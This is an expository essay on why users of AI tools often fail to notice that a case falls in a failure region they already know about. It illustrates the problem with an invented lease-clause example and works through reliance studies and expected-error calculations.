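# Failing to recognise that a case falls in an AI's known failure region

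## What a known failure region is and what using it requires

An AI system that performs well overall, for example at reading contracts or hotel reviews, tends to do clearly worse on certain kinds of case. Its developers or outside evaluators can often identify these and warn users. The warning helps only if the user notices when it applies. People can know exactly when an AI tends to be wrong, say so when asked, and still accept its answer on a case of that kind.

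In an invented example, a lawyer uses an AI assistant to read leases, and she knows that it misreads clauses containing exceptions to exceptions. A client who rents a warehouse wants to know who pays for storm damage to the roof. The clause makes the tenant responsible for all roof repairs, "save that" the landlord bears the cost of storm damage "unless" the tenant has let the gutters block. The tenant has let them block, so the tenant must pay, but the assistant answers that the landlord pays. The lawyer accepts this answer. She had learned of the weakness in the words "exceptions to exceptions", and she doesn't recognise it in a lease that never uses the word "exception".

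A *failure region* is a set of cases on which an AI has a clearly higher error rate than it does elsewhere, though it may still be right on most of them. A *known* failure region is one that the user has heard about or learned and can state when asked. The *failure description* is the wording that conveys the region to users, such as "clauses containing exceptions to exceptions" or "reviews of fewer than 50 words". *Membership* is whether a given case belongs to the region. *Reliance* means adopting the AI's answer as one's own decision. A *recognition failure* happens when a user, when deciding, does not identify a case as belonging to a region that she can state.

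The lawyer relied on a wrong answer in a failure region she knew about. Her acceptance of the answer does not by itself show that she failed to recognise that the case fell in that region.

### The mental model as a function

Researchers who study human-AI teams usually describe what the user knows as a mental model of when the AI errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the simplest form of this model as a function m: x′ → {T, F}, where x′ is the features of a case that are available to the person, T means that she trusts the AI to get the case right, and F means that she does not. A workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), uses x instead of x′, which hides the possibility that the person sees less of the case than the AI does. The AI's *error boundary* is a second function, f: (x, h(x)) → {T,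 F}, which gives whether the AI's output h(x) is correct for each input x. The user decides well to the extent that m agrees with f.

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how well people's beliefs about where an AI fails match where it actually fails. Online workers checked objects on an imaginary assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin, and could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer. For one worker, Marvin erred whenever the object was a small circle. That worker could learn the wrong rule by over-generalising, and distrust Marvin on all small shapes, or by over-fitting, and distrust it only on small red circles.

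The same paper lists several things that the simple form omits. A fuller model could return a probability and take into account the AI's output and stated confidence. The person and the AI may also use different features, as when a doctor knows that a patient skips her medication but the health record does not show it.

A function assigns a value to every input at once, but a person has to work out the value for each new case. The definition also omits how she does this, and that omission matters more for the lawyer. She returns F when given the phrase "a clause with an exception to an exception", but T when given the roof clause. The notation can represent this only as her mental model having the wrong value for the roof clause, although she could state the correct rule throughout and just failed to recognise a case of it.

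Something similar may have happened in the game. According to the published record, the worker with the small circles learned to override Marvin on small red ones, then on small blue ones, but later accepted a wrong answer on a small red one again. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as a stage in refining her mental model. She could equally have failed to apply a rule she already knew, since a log of accepted and overridden answers is consistent with both explanations.

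### Six steps from the rule to a better decision

The function doesn't show the six things that have to happen for the lawyer to end up with a better decision than the assistant's.

1. She knows the rule: the assistant misreads exceptions to exceptions.
2. She thinks of it now, with the roof clause in front of her.
3. She sees the relevant features, namely that "save that" takes something out of the tenant's duty and that "unless" puts part of it back.
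4. She judges membership: this structure is an exception to an exception, so the clause belongs to the region.
5. She decides not to rely on the assistant's answer.
6. She finds a better answer, by working through the clause herself or by asking someone who can.

Recognition failure covers the second to fourth steps. It does not include cases where the user doesn't know the rule, or where she identifies the clause correctly but accepts the answer anyway, perhaps because she is in a hurry. All three failures look the same to an observer, and researchers can tell them apart only with experiments that hold some of the steps fixed.

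The steps need not happen in the order listed. Spotting the nested "unless" may be what reminds a lawyer of the warning. She may also skip most of the steps. If she reads every clause herself before looking at the assistant's answer, she will catch the error without thinking about failure regions, so a correct override doesn't prove that she recognised one. For a user who does go through the steps, though, a small chance of failure at each one adds up. If she has the rule, and each of the other five steps succeeds nine times in ten once the earlier ones have succeeded, she reaches a better answer in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases.

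A user can miss a case that is inside the region or wrongly place a case there, and a fair measure of recognition has to count both errors. The *hit rate* is the share of cases inside the region that the user identifies as inside. The *false alarm rate* is the share of cases outside the region that she identifies as inside. A lawyer who flagged every clause in the lease would have a perfect hit rate, even though the warning had not helped her tell which clauses were inside the region.

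Recognising that a case falls in a known failure region does not by itself make rejecting the AI's answer the right choice. In the Marvin game, a worker earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the compute button. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting breaks even when 0.04p = 0.16(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. In a region where Marvin was right nine times in ten, a worker should still have accepted, even if Marvin hardly ever erred elsewhere. The fifth step therefore requires some idea of the error rate and of how bad an error would be, and many failure descriptions include neither.

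The last step is easy in the game, because the button always gives the right answer. Most users have no such button. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a simulated AI. For some participants, a note appeared beside each review of fewer than 50 words and each review with more than three exclamation marks, giving the AI's accuracy on reviews of that type. The AI was right on 40% of the short reviews and 20% of the exclamatory ones. These participants had no recognising left to do, and they still did not judge the marked reviews significantly better than people who saw the AI's answer without a note. (There were only about 25 people in each condition, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.)

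Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. That places some of the trouble in the fifth step as well as the sixth. Because there were only two labels, participants who reversed the AI's answer on every exclamatory review would have been right four times in five. In the same study's bird-identification task, notes about two easily confused woodpeckers did raise accuracy on those birds, which people could tell apart reasonably well without the AI.

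### Knowing that an AI makes mistakes

Many people know that AI makes mistakes. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 960 people in the United States, which used short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Some participants read only what the chatbot was for, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and described what could go wrong. Hallucination, meaning made-up content, came up in 26.7% of these answers, and poor or unsatisfactory output in 27.8%. One participant called AI a great tool "as long as you are aware that it can make mistakes". Problems that arise earlier, for instance in how developers collect training data, came up rarely.

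Awareness of that kind doesn't amount to knowing a failure region. Li and colleagues asked about kinds of failure, not the weak spots of any particular system, so their survey can't show how many people know of a failure region. "It can make mistakes" applies equally to every input, so it gives the lawyer no reason to treat the roof clause differently from the parking clause. With only that warning, she can be a little more suspicious of everything or check whatever matters most.

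One survey respondent had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a guest with a nut allergy, because a mistake "could be life and death". That is a sensible policy, but it is based on how serious an error would be, not on a belief that the AI is worse at nut-free recipes than at others. Knowing a failure region means knowing where errors are more likely, which a user cannot work out from the stakes.

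The survey probably overstates how common even the general awareness is. Most participants (93%) already used generative AI, and the paper does not claim that the sample represents the country. Of the answers explaining participants' opinions of the technology's capabilities, 54.8% were purely positive.

### How developers find failure regions and tell users about them

You can't tell from an overall accuracy figure where the errors lie, so somebody has to collect errors and group them. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to do this for large language models. The program generates test questions with checkable answers, looking both for new topics and for close variants of questions that the tested model has already got wrong. It then clusters the failures and compares those at the edge of each cluster with similar questions that the model got right. A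 language model uses this comparison to describe what the failures share, and including the successes is meant to keep the description from being too broad. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups test items by which models pass and fail them together.

Huang and colleagues want the clusters in ProbeLLM to capture *how* a model fails, so the material they cluster includes an account of each error drawn from the correct answer. These clusters are not quite failure regions, because a user deciding whether to accept an answer does not have the correct one. She needs a description that identifies the case by something she can find in it.

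Developers can then teach users what they have found before those users start using the system, which researchers call *onboarding*, or show a note beside the case, as in the hotel-review experiment. The most common method is probably a list in the product's documentation. Anthropic's *Vision* guide warns of mistakes on "low-quality, rotated, or very small images under 200 pixels" and of imprecise counts where there are many small objects. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar list for its Nova models that includes counting and small text in images. A user can check an image's size in pixels, but she has to judge for herself whether it is "low-quality". Anthropic's list gives no error rates.

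Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions tell people what to do and be short and easy to remember, and that developers reserve them for common or serious failures. The assistant's rule about exceptions to exceptions meets that standard fairly well. It is short and concerns something lawyers meet all the time, but the lawyer still did not recognise that it applied to her clause.

### A documented region in contract-like rules

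The lawyer is invented, but her assistant's weakness resembles one reported in *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), which tested language models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 scenarios correctly under a made-up statute on certifying spacecraft. It also failed all 70 reruns of the other seven scenarios, ten for each, so these were not chance slips. Frontier models made no errors on 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, which offered several routes to eligibility without the deep nesting. In every mistake in the March tests, the models rejected applicants who qualified or claims that were valid.

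Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result, since their company, Aethis, is deploying a rule engine that does the same job without using a language model to make each decision. But *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) found a related problem when it tested three models on 58 scenarios under each of ten contracts. Where no clause governed the scenario, the models often classified the claim as denied. Some of this may be a dispute over convention, since the benchmark's rules require "not applicable" in such cases and a reader could argue for "denied".

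Repairing the model instead of warning its users about a known failure region can introduce new errors. When Simpson and colleagues added instructions aimed at this weakness, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

Developers sometimes repair a failure region, and users may not hear of it. When Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test in April, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 1.5% of the scenarios, down from 10%, though the model name was the same and no change had been announced. A lawyer who had learned the rule in March would by then have been distrusting answers that were nearly always right. An update that introduces errors where the AI used to be reliable is more dangerous. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's predictions for elderly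 patients. The developer then replaces the AI, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor still recognises these patients easily, but her rule, which was correct when she learned it, now leads her to accept the wrong predictions.

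## Telling a missed case apart from other reasons for accepting a wrong answer

Like the doctor with her elderly patients, the lawyer may have recognised that her clause fell in the failure region and accepted the wrong answer anyway. She may have noticed the exception to an exception, reread the clause and reached the same wrong conclusion as the assistant. Or she may have doubted the answer but trusted the assistant's reading more than her own, or had too little time before a meeting to check it. Telling her that the clause belonged to the region would not have helped in any of these cases.

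A user who accepts an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she takes the AI's answer when her own would have been different. This is narrower than acceptance, and the difference can be large. Suppose an AI errs on 60 of the 100 cases in a region, each case has two possible answers, and a user working alone errs on 20% of cases, independently of the AI. She would give the AI's wrong answer on 12 of those 60 cases without the AI.

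A person who recognises that a case is in the failure region may still accept a wrong answer out of deference to the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems. Even when they were highly confident in their own answer, they kept it only 38.1% of the time, often revising it with material from the AI. This served them well overall, as the teams got 81.7% of the questions right and the humans alone got only slightly more than a third. But a person with that habit will also accept wrong answers inside a failure region, even when she knows the case is there.

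### A test for each step

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by doing part of the user's work for her and checking whether the errors go away. Four tests cover most of the six steps from knowing a rule to reaching a better decision.

| Test | What the user does | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Says when the AI tends to be wrong | She does not know the region, so she cannot have a recognition failure |
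| Sort cases without deciding them | Says whether each case is inside or outside the region | She does not see the relevant features, or cannot match them to the description |
| Decide with membership marked | Answers each case with a correct label showing whether it is inside | She does not override the AI when she should, or has no better answer |
| Answer unaided | Answers each case without seeing the AI's answer | She has no better answer |

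The first test, asking participants for the rule, belongs at the end of an experiment, because asking earlier would remind them of it. Researchers can't safely skip it, since participants may not know the rule. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, recall an earlier study in which some of them asked participants to describe the regions where a synthetic AI did well or badly. Only half did so accurately. Those participants also performed better, though they may simply have been more careful.

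Sorting measures the hit rate and the false alarm rate directly, but asking users to sort cases reminds them of the rule. A lawyer who sorts clauses almost perfectly when asked about nested exceptions may still overlook one when she is trying to find out who pays for a roof. No test in the table separately measures whether users think of the rule unprompted. If a user sorts well, and decides well when the cases are marked but badly when they aren't, the most likely explanation is that she didn't think of the rule.

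Unaided answers are necessary because a person who is good at recognising an AI's failures can still have low accuracy when working with it. As Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, someone may rightly decide not to use the AI and then fail to solve the problem herself.

### What hits and false alarms are worth

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 100 lie in the failure region. The AI errs on 60% of those and on 5% of the other 900. The user errs on 20% of the cases she decides herself, inside or outside the region. If she accepts every answer from the AI, she makes 60 + 45 = 105 errors. If she ignores the AI, she makes 200, so she does better with it than without it.

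Now suppose that she decides a case herself whenever she thinks it is inside the region, and otherwise accepts the AI's answer. With perfect recognition, she makes 20 errors inside the region and accepts the AI's 45 errors outside it, for a total of 65. With a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms, she decides 50 of the region's cases herself and gets 10 wrong. She also accepts 30 wrong answers on the 50 cases she misses and the same 45 outside the region, for a total of 85.

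False alarms quickly reduce this gain. At a false alarm rate of 10%, she also decides 90 cases from outside the region herself. The AI would have made 4.5 errors on these, and she makes 18. Her total rises to 98.5 errors, which cancels about two thirds of the benefit from her hits.

The general formula needs a few symbols. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of cases inside and outside the region, a₁ and a₀ the AI's error rates on them, u the user's own error rate, h her hit rate and f her false alarm rate. The expected number of errors is

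E = N₁[hu + (1 − h)a₁] + N₀[fu + (1 − f)a₀].

Collecting the terms in h and f gives

E = (N₁a₁ + N₀a₀) − hN₁(a₁ − u) + fN₀(u − a₀).

The first bracket is the number of errors the AI makes alone. The next term is the number of errors the user avoids through hits, and the last is the number she adds through false alarms. With the numbers above, E = 105 − 40h + 135f. The coefficient of f is much larger than that of h because there are nine times as many cases outside the region as inside it.

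She breaks even with accepting everything when the last two terms cancel:

f* = h × N₁(a₁ − u) / [N₀(u − a₀)].

Here, recognition reduces errors only if the false alarm rate stays below 0.296h, where h is the hit rate. That limit is about 15% at a hit rate of 50%, and about 30% for a user who catches every case in the region. For recognition to help, the AI has to be wrong more often than the user on the cases she takes over, which requires more than 27% of those cases to lie in the region. The rarer the region, the stricter the limit. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases belonged to it, the limit at a 50% hit rate would be less than 3%.

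The weakest assumption is the user's constant error rate of 20%, because cases that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people. If she erred on 50% of the region's cases, perfect recognition would save 10 errors instead of 40, and at a hit rate of 50% the break-even false alarm rate would fall below 4%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this kind of dependence more generally. In its model, the team's accuracy depends on how much the worker's information overlaps with the AI's and on the worker's awareness and trust, and a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

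Different failures can also produce the same number of errors. Each row below describes a user who raises no false alarms and makes 85 errors in the 1,000 cases.

| What goes wrong | Hit rate when sorting | Errors in 1,000 once cases are marked | Errors on the region's 100 cases, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises only half of the region's cases | 50% | 65 | 20 |
| She recognises them all but still accepts the AI's answer on half | 100% | 85 | 20 |
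| She recognises and decides them all herself, but errs on 40% of them | 100% | 85 | 40 |

Measuring only accuracy would not distinguish these users. Marking the region's cases would help only the user who misses half of them. The user who errs on 40% of the cases needs better training in the task, and the one who recognises them but still accepts the AI's answer needs a reason to trust herself more.

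### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues split a user's losses into two parts without labelling individual cases. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's answer as often as she does, but on the best possible choice of cases. *Discrimination loss* is how much worse she does than this ideal, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. *Reliance loss* is how much worse this ideal does than one who is free to choose how often to accept, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.

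The idea carries over roughly to the user who makes 98.5 errors. She takes over 140 cases, 50 inside the region and 90 outside. If she had chosen her 140 cases perfectly, she would have covered all 100 in the region plus 40 others, and made 71 errors. With perfect recognition, she would have made 65. So of her 33.5 extra errors, only 6 come from taking over too many cases and 27.5 from taking over the wrong ones.

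Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed the experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They accepted its answers too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting them on the wrong questions.

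The experiment compared ways of explaining the AI's answers and did not teach anyone a failure region. Discrimination loss therefore includes the errors of people who had no idea where the AI was weak, even though it looks like a recognition problem. The main calculation also overstates the loss, because its ideal decision-maker in effect knows how each question turned out. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a coarser estimate, so the pattern is probably real. The pattern shows that people could not tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, but not whether a description of the bad ones would have helped.

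### Notes on the case itself

Cabrera and colleagues attached descriptions to the cases themselves. Besides the hotel reviews, they used two tasks with ten possible labels each, naming the landscape in a satellite image and naming the bird in a photograph. For each task, they assigned 25 people to work alone, 25 to see the AI's answer, and 25 to see the answer together with notes attached to cases from two failure regions. They later excluded 16 of the 225 participants, mostly for failing an attention check.

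Everyone judged 30 cases. Twenty came from the whole dataset, and the simulated AI was right on 19 of these. The other ten came from two failure regions, five from each, and the AI was right on two of the five in one region and one of the five in the other. In the satellite task, one region was clouds and glaciers and the other was meadows and golf courses. In the bird task, one was two species of wren and the other was two species of woodpecker. In both tasks, the note gave how often the AI confused the two classes in a region.

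The notes clearly improved on the AI's answer alone in only one of the six regions, the woodpeckers. Even there, they mostly undid harm from the AI's answer. People who saw only the answer did worse than people who worked without it, but people who also saw the notes did not.

A note could help little with the satellite images, because people working alone got about 90% of them right, and those who saw the AI's answer corrected its mistakes without prompting. On the hotel reviews, unaided accuracy was 56%, not far above guessing. If that average holds for the short reviews, a person who recognised one as a likely AI failure and judged it herself would cut her chance of error from 60% to 44%. Over five short reviews, recognising every one would prevent less than one error on average.

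People with notes outperformed people working alone on the reviews and the birds overall, by 14 and 8 percentage points respectively at the midpoints of the reported intervals, but they did not significantly outperform people who had the AI's answer without notes. Cabrera and colleagues attribute part of the gain to people relying more on the AI where no note appeared, as though they took a missing note for reassurance. That is plausible, but on those cases the significant differences they report are between working alone and having the AI, not between having the AI with notes and having it without them.

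The experiment provides limited evidence about recognition because the comparison group had never heard of the regions. People who saw a note learned both that the AI confuses two woodpeckers and that the bird in front of them was one of the two. Either piece of information could explain the improvement on woodpeckers, so it doesn't show that people who already know about the confusion overlook it. The cases where notes didn't help are more informative. If people do no better after being told both the rule and that it applies, then telling them that it applies would hardly have helped if they already knew the rule.

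The comparison group also had some knowledge of the AI's weaknesses. A third of the cases came from failure regions, which made those weaknesses unusually easy to notice. One participant who had seen no notes wrote that the AI got the main class of bird right but "might get the sub class incorrect".

A comparison within one region uses only about 125 judgements per condition. Even if the judgements were all independent, the experiment would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from the notes only if they raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points or more. Participants also had some reason to defer to the AI, because Cabrera and colleagues had told them it was 90% accurate, when it was right on 22 of the 30 cases.

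An exploratory analysis found that people with notes began the reviews at about the same accuracy as people with only the AI's answer, then improved by 0.62 percentage points per review, or about 18 points over the session. The notes had identified the cases from the beginning, so participants were not getting better at recognising them. They may have been learning how to respond to a note or its absence.

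### Marks for people who have learned the regions

To isolate recognition, an experimenter has to tell people who already know the failure regions which cases fall in them. Mozannar and colleagues came closer to doing this. In their main study, participants looked at blurred photographs taken from a car and said whether each showed a traffic light. An algorithm had found ten groups of images for which people should change how much they used the AI.

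Onboarding covered the groups one at a time. A participant judged an example and learned whether she and the AI were right. She then read a description of the group, how accurate humans and the AI were on it, and a recommendation on whether to use the AI. She could also look at more examples, and at the end she repeated any lesson she had got wrong. In some conditions, the recommendation and description then appeared beside the AI's answer on new images.

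A second study used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, with answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. Each condition had about 50 participants, who judged 20 images or 15 questions. "AI used" in the table is the share of cases in which participants pressed a button to take the AI's answer. They were asked not to press it if they had reached the same answer without help.

| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Traffic lights: AI used | Exam questions: correct | Exam questions: AI used |
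|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| With AI and marks | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
| With AI and onboarding | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| With AI, onboarding and marks | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only significant improvement over the plain AI condition in either study. When trained users also saw the marks, their accuracy was 2.7 points lower and they took 7.6 seconds per image instead of 5.9. Neither onboarding nor marks helped on the exam questions.

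At face value, the traffic-light result is evidence against recognition being the limiting step. If trained users had been missing cases they knew how to describe, marks should have helped them catch some of those cases. Untrained users did seem to benefit from marks, though the benefit was not significant. One would expect this pattern if training had already taught people to recognise the cases, so that marks added nothing.

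A large benefit to trained users from these particular marks looks unlikely, even allowing for chance. If the two scores are treated as independent, the reported standard errors put the effect of the marks between a loss of about 6 points and a gain of about 1. A paired comparison would be better, because the same people produced both scores, but the paper tests each condition only against the plain AI condition.

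Each mark was a recommendation either to use the AI's answer or to work alone, not a warning that the image belonged to a failure region. When trained users saw the marks, their use of the AI rose from 25.5% to 66.5%. Either most of the marks must have favoured using the AI, or trained users must have followed mainly those that did. In both cases, the marks encouraged users to accept more answers, so they are a poor way to test whether people miss the cases where they should accept fewer.

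The marks were not very accurate either, and participants were warned of this in the instructions. In a simulation, Mozannar and colleagues paired the AI with an imaginary person who was right on 80% of the images, and used ten regions from the same algorithm to choose whose answer to use. This combination was right on 82.2% of the images. Trained users without marks were right on 82.6%, so always following marks of that quality might not have improved their score.

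It is also doubtful that anyone *knew* these regions. One description covers "various outdoor scenes during the daytime or nighttime" with multiple cars, traffic lights and signs. A participant could memorise this and still be unable to tell which images it excludes. She may have benefited from the practice, examples and feedback in onboarding without learning a rule she could state. The traffic-light study therefore provides little evidence about known failure regions in the strict sense.

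The exam subjects were much clearer, but participants had little to gain from using them to decide when to answer without the AI. A card shown to all participants, including those without onboarding, gave the AI's accuracy as 43% on machine learning and 85% on management and marketing. People working alone were right on 52.8% of all questions. If they did equally well in each subject, answering a machine-learning question themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer would improve the chance of being correct by about 10 points, while doing so on a marketing question would reduce it by about 32. A false alarm would therefore lose about three times as much accuracy as a hit would gain.

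That may be why marks without onboarding seemed to lower accuracy on the exam questions from 75.0% to 69.8%. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. People who saw the marks used the AI less and spent six seconds longer on each question. Some of them were probably working out answers that the AI already had right.

Because of the card, the study also had no strictly untaught group. All participants had seen that GPT-3.5-turbo was weak on machine learning, moral scenarios and global facts, so onboarding could only add detail. Many of the model's one-sentence explanations also included a statement that it could not answer the question, which gave participants further help.

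Both AI systems are old. The object detector dates from 2015, and GPT-3.5-turbo answered 69% of the exam questions correctly when the researchers evaluated it. A system's age need not affect people's willingness to follow a warning, but it does affect how useful the warning is. A better AI makes fewer errors outside its failure regions, so a false alarm does more harm, and users may do no better than the AI in the failure regions that remain.

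Together, the two papers make it doubtful that missed cases were the main obstacle in these tasks. Participants often had no better answer to give, and the marks were sometimes poor advice. The lawyer, by contrast, could have read the roof clause correctly if she had realised she needed to.

### The experiment that would decide it

The last four rows of the table already cross onboarding with marking. A decisive version of this comparison would use a region that people can state, marks that are always correct, and participants who can outperform the AI inside the region.

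Researchers could run the experiment with law students reading leases. They would choose an assistant that errs on 60% of clauses with an exception to an exception and on 5% of others, and would first check that students working alone err on about 20% of both types. They would then randomly assign the students to four groups. Two groups would learn the rule and its error rate, while the other two would spend the same amount of time learning something unrelated about the assistant. In one taught and one untaught group, every clause would carry a label giving the assistant's error rate for that type, either 60% or 5%. If only the high-error clauses had labels, the labels would also alert students to try harder on them.

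Comparing the two taught groups measures recognition. Suppose that taught students without labels err on 40% of the region's clauses. If taught students with labels err on only 20%, the unlabelled group was failing to recognise cases of a rule it knew. If both groups err on 40%, the problem comes after recognition, and the students' unaided answers show whether they lack a better answer or are ignoring one. If both groups instead err on only 20%, failure to recognise cases isn't adding errors, perhaps because the students read every clause carefully whatever the assistant's answer.

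The untaught groups help researchers detect other effects of teaching. A student who has learned why nested exceptions confuse the assistant may also read them better herself. Taught students would then outperform untaught ones even when both saw labels, and a researcher who used only a simple before-and-after test of onboarding would mistake the improvement in reading for an improvement in recognition.

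After the last decision, everyone in the taught groups would state the rule and sort a new set of clauses by whether it applied. The sorting would show whether misses came with many false alarms, which the decisions alone show only indirectly. Another taught group could see the rule on screen beside every clause, without being told whether it applied. If this worked as well as the labels, the students had been forgetting the rule, but if it did not help at all, they had been unable to match the rule to the clause.

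The experiment would have to be larger than either published study. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 30% to 20% inside the region, each group would need to make about 290 judgements of region clauses. If all the judgements were independent, 29 students could make ten each, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so each group would perhaps need twice as many students. If only one clause in ten came from the region, each student would have to read 100 clauses. Researchers could shorten the session by using a higher proportion of region clauses, but then students would see the problem so often that they would be unlikely to forget to look for it.

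## Regions defined by features the user cannot see or establish

In the proposed experiment with law students, the text of a clause shows whether it contains an exception to an exception, so a student who misses one could have found it. Other failure regions depend on features that take work to check or that the user cannot check. A user can then remember the failure description exactly, read every case carefully, and still accept wrong answers inside the region.

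The table sorts features by what a user needs in order to check them. This ordering does not come from the research literature.

| What the user needs | Example of a failure description |
|---|---|
| A glance at the case | Photographs taken at night |
| A count or a measurement | Reviews of fewer than 50 words |
| Information that the case does not show | X-rays from one hospital's older scanner |
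| The correct answer | X-rays of a collapsed lung, when the question is whether the lung has collapsed |

The same feature can belong in different rows for different people. A radiologist spots a chest drain on an X-ray at once, but a patient probably doesn't. Software can also change the row, for example by showing a review's word count so that nobody has to count the words. Many descriptions combine features from several rows.

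### Features that take counting

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe an experiment they ran with the strategy game StarCraft II for a US defence research programme on explainable AI. Experienced players fought waves of enemies and could choose whether to use an AI helper. The researchers had built failures into the helper, so that in certain situations its soldiers stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. In one version, this happened whenever an enemy stood in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines.

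A player can see at a glance whether an enemy is in that quarter, but to tell whether the number of Marines is odd or even, she has to count them exactly in the middle of a fight. A rough count is often enough for a rule such as "fewer than 50 words", because a mistake of one matters only near the limit. When the rule depends on odd or even, a mistake of one always gives the wrong answer. Each Marine that dies also changes the answer, so a correct count soon goes out of date.

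After seeing explanations of the helper's behaviour, players often avoided having to count Marines by using their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter. The helper failed only when an enemy was in that quarter and the number of Marines also met a condition, so with no enemy there the number didn't matter.

A player could also have ignored the number of Marines and distrusted the helper whenever an enemy was in that quarter. Suppose an enemy is there 40% of the time and the number of Marines is odd half the time, independently. The failure region then covers 20% of the game. She would catch all of it but also raise false alarms during 25% of the remaining time, so half of her alarms would be false.

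The explanations improved the players' scores and their choice of when to use the helper. But players could avoid the failure without counting, so the improvement doesn't show that they recognised when they were in the failure region. Some players understood a correct explanation but didn't believe it, because no human would fail in that way.

Druce and colleagues invented their rule, but ordinary failure regions can also depend on quantities. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that language models make more errors when a problem needs more steps, comes with a longer text or involves more things to keep track of. Models that could reliably count one word in a passage did considerably worse at counting several words at once. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a hundred-step solution contains an error about 63% of the time.

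A user can easily count the words she has asked a model to look for, but she may not know how many steps a solution takes until somebody has solved the problem. Newer models can probably manage longer problems before their errors become common, but that doesn't make the steps any easier to count.

### Features that never reach the user

A radiologist looking at an X-ray may not know which scanner produced it, but she can often find out, so she can still use a warning about one hospital's older scanner. But some properties of an image are not recorded. Developers of medical AI usually look for systematic failures by splitting their test data by recorded attributes such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this method misses failures that arise from unrecorded properties of the image signal. Grouping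 images by a neural network's internal representation of them may also miss these failures, because training encourages the network to ignore such variations. Even if developers find such a region, they cannot tell the radiologist what to look for.

The relevant feature can also be a property of the model. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that such a model should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even if the task has only one right answer. They tested this with tasks such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

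McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made less probable versions of them by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffling the result. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" before shuffling. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly but only 13% of the improbable ones. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a list, the figures were 97% and 53%.

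Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the output fits the input, and the second is how common the output is in general. Only one decoded message fits a given coded one, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a model learns this factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain, and the second factor then favours the most common one.

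In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text. Suppose that for the list of 29 letters the first factor is 0.5 for "29" and 0.3 for "30", and that "30" is four times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.5 to 1.2, and "30" wins. For a list of 30 letters, with the first two figures exchanged, "30" wins by 2.0 to 0.3 and is correct. (McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally makes this calculation.)

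A user who knows that a model errs when the correct answer is improbable can do little with that knowledge, because she needs the correct answer to find out whether it is improbable. Suppose she asks the model to decode a message. She may be able to tell an ordinary sentence from a strange one, but she has only the coded text, and all coded text looks like nonsense to her.

The model's output can also mislead the user. When GPT-4 had to move certain words in a jumbled sentence, it rearranged much of the sentence and changed "few" to "flew", which made the result more like normal English. If errors tend to make output look more normal, a normal-looking output could be either the right answer to an ordinary case or the wrong answer to a strange one.

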